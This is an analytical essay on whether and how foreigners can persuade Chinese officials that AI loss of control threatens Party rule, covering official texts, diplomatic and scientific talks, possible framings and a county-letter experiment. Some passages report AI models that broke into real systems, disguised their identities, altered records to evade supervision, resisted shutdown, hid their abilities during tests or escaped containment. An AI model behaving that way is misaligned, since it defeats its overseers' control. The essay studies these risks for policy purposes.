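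Lily Kuo of the New York Times, whose report Infobae published in Spanish, read Chen's article the other way. She called it the most detailed and senior statement so far of how Beijing sees AI's security risks, and contrasted it with the American debate, which has focused on AI escaping human control or endangering humanity. In her account, Chen wanted tighter Party control of AI to protect political stability, defend against cyberattacks and disinformation, and compete militarily.

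Kuo's reading fits the Chinese text much better. The six risks include the threat to Party rule that the Los Angeles Times described, but they attribute it to hostile people using deepfakes. Chen's text is therefore not proof that Beijing already accepts the regime-security argument.

An unnamed American official also told the Los Angeles Times that Chen's blunt assessment accurately reflected private thinking inside Xi's government. This could be important evidence, because public texts cannot reveal private thinking, but it is unclear whether the official meant what Chen wrote or the newspaper's version of it. If the official meant what Chen wrote, the comment confirmed that Chinese leaders privately worry about foreign propaganda, hacking and spying, which is no surprise. If the official meant the newspaper's version, he or she may have known of a real fear of runaway AI. The newspaper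 did not explain how the official knew. The administration was also divided at the time over whether to negotiate with China at all, so an account of frightened Chinese leaders would have been useful to one side.

Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, saw Chen's article as Beijing setting a red line before the talks with Washington. He told the New York Times that Beijing was treating AI safety as a matter of rivalry, not as a shared humanitarian mission. He thought China would never give up data sovereignty or political security for an international safety agreement.

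Gao was interpreting one article by one minister, and Xi's discussion of human control with Trump in November suggests that rivalry did not rule out the subject. But if Gao is right about political security, persuading officials that AI control is a political security question would move it into the area where they are least willing to accept foreign inspectors or conditions. They might still sign an agreement that they thought protected the Party, but they would probably insist on checking compliance themselves.

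Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution spoke to both newspapers, and his comments help reconcile their accounts. Discussing Chen's article with the New York Times, he gave the example of a deepfake of Xi making an announcement he never made, which could spread quickly and cause chaos. He told the Los Angeles Times that China was growing more concerned about loss of control and was closely watching incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, citing a July speech by Xi and a growing number of official documents. So both fears exist, but Chen's list of risks doesn't include loss of control.

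Kuo's reading also makes the foreign ministry's behaviour that week easier to understand. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, complained about "threat narratives" after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for democracies to keep their lead over China. Most of the dangers on Chen's list come from abroad, several of them from American companies or the American government, so it is less odd that one ministry published the list while another accused Americans of exaggerating AI's dangers.

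### What officials and state researchers write about loss of control

The *AI Safety Governance Framework* of September 2024 contains one of the clearest official descriptions of the danger. It was published by TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee that works closely with the CAC. Most of the document covers familiar problems such as bias, data leaks and criminal use. Under ethical risks, however, it raises a possibility close to what Musk says he warned about: a future AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and competes with people for control.

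The framework mentions ideological security in a section on generated content. It discusses power-seeking AI in a different section, as a problem for humanity. Its remedies include emergency controls for AI used in government and critical infrastructure, and the ability to return quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident.

A second version of the framework followed in September 2025. China's national internet emergency centre drafted it with research institutes and companies, under the CAC's guidance. The new version made preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles and treated the danger as one that could threaten human survival. It also proposed grading risks by a system's uses, level of intelligence and scale of deployment. The framework is guidance, so a company does not break the law merely by ignoring it, but it gives officials approved language for discussing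 the subject.

Xi used similar language when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He said that AI should become a "trusted tool" for humanity and must always stay under human control. He argued that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly governments need to improve their measures against loss of control. He called for a system of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Xinhua quoted these remarks in its commentary on the speech, *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), and none of them refers to the Party's rule.

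It is harder to know what Xi meant by 失控 ("loss of control"). Xinhua's reporters wrote of machines that "think autonomously", but the dangers they listed were biased algorithms, people trapped in information bubbles, and data abuse that invades privacy or endangers security. They did not mention machines resisting shutdown. Xi's own proposals also included preventing abuse and malicious use. His speech is good evidence that the top leadership considers loss of control a legitimate concern, but weaker evidence that it means an escaped superintelligence by the term.

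The most concrete of these texts is by Hu Naying, deputy head of the safety governance department at the AI institute of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research body under the industry ministry. Hu's article on AI systems exceeding their authority, *AI越界警示*, appeared in Xinhua's daily newspaper, 新华每日电讯, on 28 October 2026. It begins with recent cases in which models under test broke into real systems, disguised their identities and altered records to avoid supervision. CAICT ran its own tests to reproduce the behaviour and found that, under certain conditions, some frontier models exceeded their authorisation and attacked real systems.

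That last finding is more useful than another American incident report for convincing Chinese officials that the problem exists. It also weakens the belief, which Huawei's chairman has voiced, that such risks may exist only at more advanced foreign laboratories.

Hu cautioned that the tests do not show that AI is generally out of control or conscious. Hu added that looking up published test answers does far less harm than breaking into a working computer system, and that in some of the tests, protections that ordinary users would have were switched off.

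Hu gives technical reasons for the failures. Developers who reward a model mainly for finishing a task may teach it to exploit loopholes, and a model that recognises a risk may carry on regardless. Companies also rely on instructions where they need barriers, for example by writing "do not go online" in a prompt instead of disconnecting the network. A single safety test will miss problems that appear after an update or when someone gives the system new tools.

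Hu therefore wants developers to isolate networks, give systems only the permissions they need, and have people confirm any action that involves money, important data or production equipment. Hu also wants highly autonomous models to be tested independently before release and after major changes, and calls for incident reporting, protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and shared international testing. Hu concedes that China's methods for assessing risks during research and testing, and for high-risk autonomy, still need work. Someone using the regime-security argument would welcome most of these measures from Beijing, and Hu proposes them without mentioning the Party.

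Party institutions have also taken up the subject. Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, warns of a "Chernobyl accident" in AI in the 2025 paper *从二阶防控到四阶规避*. The abstract focuses on safety thresholds, worst-case planning, backup systems and transparent algorithms. The comparison also seems well suited to an argument about regime survival, because Mikhail Gorbachev later wrote that Chernobyl was perhaps the real cause of the Soviet collapse, which the Party has studied intensively. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Central Committee's theoretical journal, carried an article on an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster. Because *Qiushi* has covered the subject, it would be hard to accuse an official who raises it of importing a foreign panic.

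The table sets the main texts beside one another.

| Text | Who wrote it | Threat | Party rule | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework, 2024 | Cybersecurity standards committee linked to the CAC | Many, including AI that copies itself and seeks power | Ideological security, but only under generated content | Emergency controls and a return to human methods |
| Framework, 2025 | National internet emergency centre and partners, guided by the CAC | Many, including loss of control that threatens human survival | Not tied to loss of control | Human control and grading of risks |
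| Speech, July 2026 | Xi Jinping | Loss of control, abuse and malicious use | Absent from the passages Xinhua quoted | Laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| *China Cyberspace*, September 2026 | Chen Yixin, minister of state security | Hostile propaganda, hacking, spying, foreign monopoly, social disruption and war | First risk and first remedy | Party leadership, monitoring, laws and Chinese technology |
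| 新华每日电讯, October 2026 | Hu Naying, state researcher | AI agents that exceed their authority | Not mentioned | Isolation, limited permissions and independent testing |

### Two vocabularies

These texts associate threats to Party survival with human enemies, while discussing loss of control as a matter of engineering or the fate of humanity. China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023 already made a similar distinction. In the text reproduced by 安全内参, a Chinese cybersecurity site, the government asks all countries to make AI safer, more reliable and more controllable, and says that AI governance affects the fate of all humanity. It separately opposes using an advantage in AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' internal affairs and "social systems". This second demand is about regime security, though in diplomatic language, and is aimed at foreign governments.

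The audience may be part of the explanation. Xi was speaking as China's president to an international conference, where it would be strange to appeal to the Party's survival rather than to humanity. In the same speech he objected to countries that stretch the idea of national security in AI and put their own security above everyone else's. Hu was writing for people who build or regulate software, and his subject was tests and permissions. Chen is a counter-intelligence minister whose job is to find enemies, and his list of risks is roughly what one would expect from someone in that role.

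The doctrine of political security may also be hard to apply to uncontrolled AI. It grew out of fears of subversion, in which people organise to remove the Party from power. An escaped AI might take power without any political objection to the Party. Officials could certainly extend the concept to cover that, as they have extended "national security" to the seabed and outer space, but they would have to describe a threat with no hostile force behind it.

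Officials may also avoid the subject out of embarrassment, though this is harder to test. An official who writes that a machine could overthrow the Party admits that the Party can be overthrown, so it is much easier to write that AI could harm mankind. If so, the public texts understate how often officials make the connection in private, and the unnamed American official may really have heard them do so. Public silence is therefore only moderate evidence that officials lack the idea.

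The two vocabularies are not entirely separate. In September 2026 Wang Lihong, a CAC official, named five AI security risks at a press conference for the national cybersecurity week, and 界面's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) lists 失控 ("loss of control") among its keywords, along with "agents" and "permissions". Keywords are weak evidence of what an official said, but cybersecurity is a natural setting for discussing the two subjects together, and the revised Cybersecurity Law now covers AI.

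A later People's Daily article, *以系统思维筑牢智能时代网络安全人民防线* (2026), opens with questions from Xi's July speech, including how people should live with machines once they begin to think. Published on 4 November, less than four months after the speech, it uses Xi's question about humanity to introduce an article about national defence. Its title is about building a "people's line of defence" in cybersecurity, a phrase associated with counter-espionage and public vigilance.

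These examples treat loss of control (失控) as a matter of national security, which is a very broad category in China. Treating it as a matter of political security (政治安全) would be a much bigger step. The clearest sign of that would be an authoritative text naming loss of control, with no foreign enemy behind it, as a threat to political security. The first risk Chen lists was an obvious place to do this, but he discusses rumours and deepfakes there instead.

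For now, an official who hears that "AI threatens the Party" already has a complete answer, which is that hostile forces are the problem and the solution is more Party leadership, more monitoring and better Chinese technology. He can agree with the foreign visitor without changing how Chinese laboratories build their most capable systems. Hu's technical case applies much more directly to those laboratories, but Hu is a deputy department head at a research institute, and a case for better testing may not carry the same weight with ministers deciding how fast China should develop AI.

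## Choosing the messenger and the listener

A minister who reads Hu Naying's case for better testing knows that it comes from inside the Chinese state. But if a foreigner tells him that uncontrolled AI would end the Party's rule, he will first wonder what the foreigner wants.

The warning sounds like the start of a demand when it comes from an American official. Washington already limits the chips that Chinese companies can buy, so a proposal for restraint looks like another attempt to hold China back. McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, writes that Chinese military strategists call arms control a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages. They also claim that Soviet concessions to Washington in arms talks contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. An official who believes this would see accepting American limits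 as a threat to the party's hold on power.

The head of an AI company is usually building the technology he warns about, and he has products to sell and competitors to hold back. A Chinese official may reasonably ask why he doesn't stop first. In August 2026 a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster made a similar point about American companies in general. According to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), the account said Washington should prove that these companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before any "substantive" talks.

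A foreign scientist can't withhold chips, and officials can meet a Nobel laureate without conceding anything. But they can also thank him and do nothing, and he has no particular expertise in how the Party keeps power.

A Chinese scientist is probably the best person to explain loss of control, because he knows the official vocabulary and which ministry matters, and he can raise the subject again next month. But he is probably also the worst placed to describe it as a threat to the Party. Speculating about the Party's fall could damage his career, while a foreigner who does so may just not be invited back.

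### Geneva, May 2024

American officials have tried to interest the Chinese government in the risk of losing control of AI, though there is no public account of them mentioning the Party's survival. Biden and Xi agreed in Woodside, California, in November 2023 that their experts should meet, and the delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times two years later that the Americans had arrived with high hopes. The Chinese side dismissed their concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to US export controls.

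The public statements give a different impression of the agenda. In the White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), Watson said that the United States had stressed safe, secure and trustworthy AI and "raised concerns over the misuse of AI, including by the PRC". She did not mention loss of control. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that she did not specify the misuse, and that China's foreign ministry described its "stern stance" on American "restrictions and pressure".

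The Chinese delegates heard about runaway AI from a government that was restricting China's access to chips and accusing China of misusing AI. RSIS, an international studies school in Singapore, concluded that the two countries could not fully separate AI talks from the rest of their relationship (RSIS 2024).

McGuire also blames the choice of delegates. He writes that Washington sent leading technical experts, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chips. But the White House listed six Chinese bodies as taking part, and only two of them, the foreign ministry and the Party's central foreign affairs office, specialise in diplomacy. The others were the science ministry, the industry ministry, the state planning commission and the CAC. These four may have sent staff from their international departments or let the diplomats speak, but they were represented at the talks and could have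 acted on a warning about runaway AI.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave the Los Angeles Times two explanations. He said that Chinese officials distrust any American initiative that involves limiting a capability and see it "as being a trap". He also said they were "not as AGI-pilled", meaning less convinced that AGI would transform everything, so loss of control seemed abstract and had little to do with how China was using AI.

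Daniel Remler, who was also in Geneva, doubts that the Chinese were as uninterested in AGI or as ignorant of its risks as they claimed. In July 2023, ten months before the talks, China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a stop button. His speech is included in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), in which the advocacy group MIRI collects such statements. It gives Remler's doubt some support, since the foreign ministry already knew of the idea of losing control of AI. But a diplomat can repeat a phrase without thinking the danger is close.

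Someone planning to use the regime-security argument needs to know which explanation is right. If the delegates really thought runaway AI was theoretical, the incidents of 2026 may have changed their minds. If they were bargaining, better evidence from another American official would not help much, and that official would have to discuss chips or leave the subject to someone else. Sullivan, Remler and McGuire all worked for the Biden administration, and the newspaper does not name its four attendees, so the Chinese side's account is mostly missing.

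The channel did produce an agreement in November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed in Peru to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan called this "a breaking of the seal". McGuire calls the agreement sensible but thinks nuclear weapons are probably the only military field where both governments would give up the advantages of AI. Even so, American officials got China to agree to one form of human control, a limit that applied equally to both sides and did not slow Chinese companies.

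### The "fearmongering" reply

On 14 September 2026 a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about an essay that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had published two days earlier. Spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that all parties should work together on AI, and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The Los Angeles Times published the Associated Press report of his answer as *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* gives a milder translation of what appears to be the same remark, "narratives of threat".

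Xi had called for measures against loss of control only two months before Guo's reply, which looks like a denial that AI is dangerous only when taken out of context. Guo was answering a question about a particular package of proposals. Amodei wanted a worldwide slowdown, which he said would require China's cooperation, but in the same essay he called a Chinese lead in AI a "grave danger" to the world and asked Washington to keep restricting chips. The Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook".

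Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that the obvious question for Beijing is what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to advanced computing. Amodei's wish to keep democracies ahead gives a Chinese official no reason to cooperate.

Other news at the time made it worse. A few days earlier, the FBI and two other American agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models. The day before Guo spoke, Trump played down calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". A company head who asks China for restraint cannot promise that his own government will also hold back.

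### What scientists report

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together leading AI researchers from China and the West. Four of them started the series in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio; Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner and dean at Tsinghua University; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who is now at Tsinghua. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the series to the Cold War scientists' conferences that won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

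At the second meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, the scientists agreed on "red lines" that would prohibit developing AI that can copy or improve itself without human direction, seek power or deceive its creators. The next day they presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), an announcement by the group that runs the dialogues, the officials "expressed enthusiasm".

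Nine weeks later, Chinese officials in Geneva were calling runaway AI an academic concern. They may not have been the same officials as in the announcement, which gives no names or ministries. It is also easy to express enthusiasm when nobody is asking for a commitment, and the organisers had every reason to report it. But the contrast is what we would expect if Chinese officials object more to Americans asking for limits than to the idea of losing control. Discussion of the subject was also spreading among Chinese scientists and policymakers at the time. In August 2024 the Carnegie Endowment (2024) found mounting evidence that China shared the concern about extreme risks, which had been unclear for most of the previous five years.

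At the fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists said that some AI systems already show a tendency to undermine their makers' control. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan both signed the statement. That same week, Hinton met Chen Jining, who runs the Party in Shanghai and sits on the 24-member Politburo. Hinton later met a vice minister of science and told him that AI "must remain under human control". Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy whose chief executive also signed the Shanghai statement, reports both meetings in its *Special Edition* (2025). It thinks it likely that Hinton raised loss of control with the officials directly, but notes that the official accounts do not specify which risks they discussed.

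The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, and its statement is mainly about misuse. The scientists warned that within a year people with very limited means would gain some of a state's hacking abilities, and that biological attacks could follow. They asked governments to agree on danger thresholds that would trigger testing and delay a model's release, and to put these in a "legal compact". Each leading country would build its own capacity to evaluate models, which avoids the problem of foreign inspectors. The statement mentions loss of control near the end, among the "broader set of risks ahead".

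Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the English original with the official Chinese translation, and the two define "non-state actors" differently. The English definition covers individuals, criminal groups and others "with intent and capacity to misuse AI capabilities", while the Chinese covers people acting without government authorisation, whose motives include ideology and financial gain. The difference may be innocent, since the statement is plainly about attackers who shut down hospitals or design pathogens, but a censor could find the Chinese definition useful because it also fits dissidents.

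The university's English account, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), describes who attended and what they signed. It reports no response from any government.

Talks about misuse have also produced results in a smaller unofficial channel. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association issued a joint statement on biosecurity and AI after a Track II meeting in Beijing in November 2025. The two sides can condemn bioterrorism more easily than they can agree on what their own laboratories should stop doing.

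### What former officials report

Two former American officials and a researcher took the warning about loss of control to China in the same month as the London meeting. Steven Kelly, of the Institute for Security and Technology in California, is a retired FBI agent who twice served on the National Security Council staff. Mark Beall directed AI strategy at the Pentagon's AI centre. Karson Elmgren, the researcher, had worked at OpenAI and the think tank RAND. They were in China from 22 to 28 April 2026 and spoke at the Shanghai Forum at Fudan University and the China and Globalization Forum in Beijing.

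Beall argued for restraint from Western and Confucian philosophy. Elmgren explained how developers can monitor a system in layers, study its internal workings and use other AI to help supervise it. Kelly presented a method that borrows from how intelligence agencies look for early signs of a crisis. None of this depends on the Party's survival. A government could start using Kelly's method right away.

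Kelly and colleagues report having substantive private conversations with researchers, officials and people from industry, and finding a basis for structured dialogue between the two countries. They are the only source for this, they name none of the Chinese participants, and they don't report that anyone changed their mind or promised anything. They also set out to show that such trips are worthwhile. Their account is good evidence that Chinese institutions will listen to concerns about loss of control, even from former American security officials, but weak evidence of what the listeners thought.

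Chinese hosts have reasons to be careful with visitors like these. In July 2026 Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an audience in San Francisco that talks let Americans see China's successes and failures in AI. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) quotes her asking whether the United States wanted to lose the ability to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". She was trying to persuade Americans that dialogue is useful, but a Chinese security officer who read the story would have learned that at least one former US official sees dialogue partly as a way to find weaknesses.

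### What each listener can do

The people who are easiest for a foreigner to meet are seldom the ones who can act on what he says.

| Listener | Can do | Cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign ministry | Put loss of control on the agenda, set conditions for talks, negotiate wording | Make a Chinese laboratory test or delay a model |
| Technology and industry regulators | Write rules, demand tests and incident reports | Decide alone that China should slow down, or bind the army |
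| Party leadership | Settle how far to trade speed for control, for companies and the army alike | Judge technical claims without advisers |
| Scientists who advise them | Explain the danger in acceptable terms, run tests, brief leaders | Commit the government to anything |

A diplomat in a formal meeting has to assume that someone will write down his answer, so he cannot agree that the Party might fall. The regime-security argument therefore leaves him little to say except that China is already managing its risks. He can say more in response to a proposal that treats both countries alike. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote in May 2026 that China would exchange methods for testing models and reports of safety incidents, but would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that Washington defines alone. Her comments appear in Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese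 experts are cautiously optimistic*.

Regulators may misunderstand the argument more than anyone else. Alvin Wang Graylin, of the Asia Society's centre on China, attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. People close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), he concludes that proposals about loss of control "are unlikely to gain traction", and that cooperation against criminals and terrorists is more promising. A CAC official could therefore take the regime-security argument as a reason to censor chatbots more strictly.

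Graylin's conclusion may be too strong. In September the standards committee TC260 published a third version of its safety framework. According to MIRI, the committee warned that self-improving AI might develop in ways humans can't anticipate or control, and covered reports of models that resisted shutdown, hid their abilities during tests or broke out of containment. The committee was clearly thinking about more than censorship. Its members can also use test results and incident logs, so a visitor would do better to bring those than a theory about the Party's future.

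Government rules matter because Graylin found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a government requirement rather than a research priority. Several people at the conference told him that a chip shortage leaves laboratories with less computing power for safety tests. This argument is convenient for anyone who wants more chips, and a foreign visitor should expect to hear it.

The regime-security argument suits the Party's leaders best, since keeping the Party in power is their job, but they are also the people a foreigner is least likely to meet. Hinton's meeting with Politburo member Chen Jining was exceptional, and Chen received him as the head of a city that wants AI companies. Graylin writes that Beijing judges regional leaders on jobs, business growth, innovation and social stability. A thriving local AI industry helps directly with the first three. An escaped superintelligence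 would be a problem for the whole country, and it would probably happen after the regional leader had moved to another post.

However, a change in the language top officials use can influence organizations far below them. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) describes officials at the Shanghai conference using careful phrases that companies would interpret as guidance.

The scientists have the best access to the leaders. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. Three months later he told the Shanghai conference that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Concordia AI says he had not previously spoken in public about such risks. By July, then, an adviser the leaders had chosen themselves was worried about loss of control, though this doesn't show what he told the Politburo in April.

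Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. An official from the state planning commission confirmed in 2025 that the association has government support. Someone with time for one meeting in Beijing should probably spend it with people like these, and bring technical evidence they can check for themselves. These experts can then judge whether to mention the Party when they brief an official. CICIR, the think tank affiliated with the MSS, is another possible route to the leadership, but a riskier one.

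### Russia, the Gulf monarchies and other authoritarian states

Chinese leaders have spoken publicly about losing control of AI, so a visitor can quote their own words to them. Using the argument on Vladimir Putin or a Gulf monarch means assuming, by analogy with China, that they also fear an AI escaping control, without statements from them to show it. A speaker should look for such statements before visiting them.

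Membership of Chinese-led bodies is a poor sign of whether a government worries about runaway AI. Russia, Kazakhstan and Belarus were reportedly among the 29 countries that founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026. Graylin describes it as a project to bring infrastructure and training to developing countries, so a government could join without having that worry. The UN's first global dialogue on AI governance, held in Geneva the same month, received more than 1,500 submissions. Most of the non-government groups ranked safety first, while governments prioritized building their own capacity.

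Accepting the argument would also require less of a state that trains no leading models. Its own laboratories are unlikely to produce a superintelligence, so nearly all of the danger comes from abroad and it has little development to restrain. Its ruler could protect his networks, support an international agreement, or set conditions on the data centres he allows into the country. When a Gulf monarchy buys American chips, an American official represents a supplier as well as a foreign power, and can write safety requirements into the sale without arguing that AI could bring down the royal family.

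The argument also changes when one person rules. A party may plan for successors it has not yet chosen, but an ageing president with no heir may care little about a danger fifteen years away. A king who expects his son to succeed him has a reason to look further ahead. Both rulers may worry more about a general or a cousin using AI to stage a coup than about uncontrolled AI.

Nuclear weapons are a more concrete subject to raise with Russia. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University has proposed extending the US–China understanding on human control of nuclear weapons to other nuclear powers, including Russia. Putin doesn't need to believe in superintelligence to want the launch decision to remain his. Moscow might also be more receptive to the proposal if it came from a Chinese official rather than an American one.

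## Choosing the wording: Party survival or other grounds for caution

A speaker can argue for the same safeguards on several grounds. Suppose a visitor wants Chinese developers to prove that they can shut down their most capable systems, and to tell the government when a system acts without permission. She could say that the Party would lose power without these measures. She could also say that humans must stay in control of AI, that terrorists and criminals could misuse it, that accidents could spread across borders, or that unreliable systems harm the economy.

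Her choice of reason matters because an official who accepts it will look for the measure that best addresses it, which may not be the one she asked for. He also has to describe the conversation to his superiors in words they will accept.

| Ground | What the listener should fear | Safeguard that follows | Unwanted measure that may follow | Could he repeat it to superiors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
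| The Party would lose power | An AI system that takes over the Party's authority | Shutdown tests, limits on the most capable systems | Censorship, secrecy, a faster Chinese programme | Only after rewriting it |
| Humans must stay in control | A system that people cannot correct or stop | Shutdown tests, human approval of risky actions | Approval as a formality, or "control" taken to mean Party control | Yes, in Xi's words |
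| Terrorists and criminals could misuse AI | People who use AI to plan attacks | Limits on access and on dangerous answers | Identity checks and monitoring for all users | Yes |
| Accidents could spread across borders | A foreign failure that reaches China or looks like an attack | Incident warnings, emergency contacts | Bans on foreign AI, with no new duties for Chinese laboratories | Yes, if both countries have the same duties |
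| Unreliable systems harm the economy | Costly failures and lost jobs | Reliability tests, fault reports | Product rules that ignore unreleased models | Yes, easily |

The last two columns are judgements, since nobody appears to have tried these wordings against one another on Chinese officials.

### What a participant can write down

According to Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, Chinese experts constantly debate how to govern AI, but few dare to contradict national policy. They must respect the Party leadership's "discourse power", its right to lead the discussion. The main conclusions of Track II talks usually reach policymakers in both countries, according to the same article. So a Chinese participant can pass on a message if they can write it down without contradicting their superiors.

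He would find that hard with the Party-survival wording. He is unlikely to write that an American predicted the end of Party rule. He could write that foreign experts consider AI a risk to political security, but his superiors would probably think of the hostile forces and deepfakes in Chen Yixin's article, not of a machine that nobody can switch off. They would then miss the warning even though he had reported it more or less honestly.

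The human-control wording is much easier to pass on. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), uses it in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). She quotes Xi's July call to "ensure that AI is always under human control", then suggests that the two countries could find common ground on testing before release and on incident reporting. A participant writing a report could likewise start with Xi's sentence, present the foreign proposal as a way to carry it out, and cite the 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear weapons as a precedent.

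The timing also helps. A column in Jewish World Review cites Concordia AI's finding that, as AI agents spread, Chinese concern has shifted from what AI systems can say to what they can do. Monthly output of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. This increase reflects researchers' interest more than ministers', but it means more people in China can explain the problem to an official.

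The weakness of this wording is that everyone already agrees with it. An official can welcome the visitor's support for human control and change nothing, because Xi's sentence does not specify a test for it.

### An experiment with threats and loyalty

People who prefer the Party-survival wording expect officials to act when someone threatens their interests. *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (Chen, Pan and Xu, 2016) provides some experimental evidence for this from a test of what makes officials in Chinese county governments answer a citizen's request.

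The researchers found forums on the government websites of 2,227 of China's 2,869 counties and managed to post on 2,103 of them. Each post was a letter from an invented man who said he and his wife had lost their jobs and had a sick mother and a son in school to support. His residential committee had told him he was not eligible for Dibao, a minimum-income benefit, and he asked the county's leader for help.

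About a quarter of the counties received only this letter. The others received it with one of three additions. In the first, the man said that people around him had the same problem and that without help they would "figure out what we can do together". In the second, he said that he would "have to report it to upper-level government officials". In the third, he described himself as a long-standing Party member who had "always followed the leadership of the Party". The researchers assigned the letters at random within each prefecture, the level of government above the county, so that regional differences would not distort the results. They checked for replies after 10 and 20 working days.

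| Addition to the letter | Letters posted | Replies | Reply rate | Detailed replies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 519 | 166 | 32% | 91 |
| Hint of collective action | 525 | 221 | 42% | 133 |
| Threat to tell superiors | 531 | 215 | 40% | 121 |
| Claim of Party loyalty | 528 | 190 | 36% | 93 |

The hint of collective action raised the reply rate by 10 percentage points, and the threat to tell superiors raised it by 8. Both increases were statistically significant, but the difference between them was not. The 4-point rise for the loyal Party member was not significant either, although loyalty did help in counties with active forums. Most people who commented on the design beforehand expected the hint of collective action to be too mild to have any effect.

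So threats worked better than deference, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to tell officials that their power is at risk. But the result transfers only weakly to national AI policy, partly because answering a letter demands far less of officials than making a leading company delay a model. Chen and colleagues counted any reply that was not automatic, even a request for the man's address, and did not measure whether anyone acted on his problem. The offices that handle these forums also already had a reason to answer, since their superiors evaluate how fast and how fully they deal with requests.

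The researchers also chose an ordinary subject, Dibao, because it exists throughout China and people often ask about it online, so their letters would not look strange or make officials suspicious of real applicants. They acknowledge that officials might respond differently to other subjects, such as reports of corruption, and national AI policy is even less like a request for welfare.

The threats in the letters also differed from a warning about superintelligence. The invented man could apparently carry out his threat within days, and officials could prevent it by helping him. No letter suggested that the Party might fall. A visitor who warns of superintelligence describes a distant danger that she can neither start nor call off. An official also has more reason to suspect her motives than an unemployed father's.

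The threat to tell superiors is probably most relevant to incident reporting. If officials respond when their superiors might learn of a failure, a reporting rule may work better when reports also reach someone above the ministry that promotes the industry. But such a rule may also encourage officials to keep failures quiet. Officials made 76% of their replies public when the letter included a hint of collective action, but only 64% when it included a threat to complain to superiors, about the same as for the basic letter. Chen and colleagues think officials facing a complaint wanted to solve the problem without spreading bad news, and a ministry might treat an AI accident the same way.

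### Misuse by "non-state actors"

Chinese experts already use the wording about misuse when they talk with foreigners. In February 2026 CISS held separate dialogues in Munich with Brookings and with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss organisation that mediates in conflicts. Both covered misuse of AI by "non-state actors". The next month CISS published *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a set of six essays on the subject.

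Two of the essays had already appeared in English in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, alongside American contributions. Kyle Chan proposes common limits on the information models give users about cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, so that attackers cannot switch to the country with the laxer rules. He also wants the two governments to share information about people who try to misuse models, and to set up a hotline in case an attacker in one country pretends to be in the other.

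Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral researcher at CISS, explains that this is easier to discuss than most security questions because both governments face similar threats, the subject is fairly technical, and neither has to limit its own AI development. Qi Haotian of Peking University wants the two sides to cooperate on specific problems without having to agree on political values, in small steps that leave room for economic growth. A Chinese participant could put nearly all of this in a report, because none of it implies that the Party is weak.

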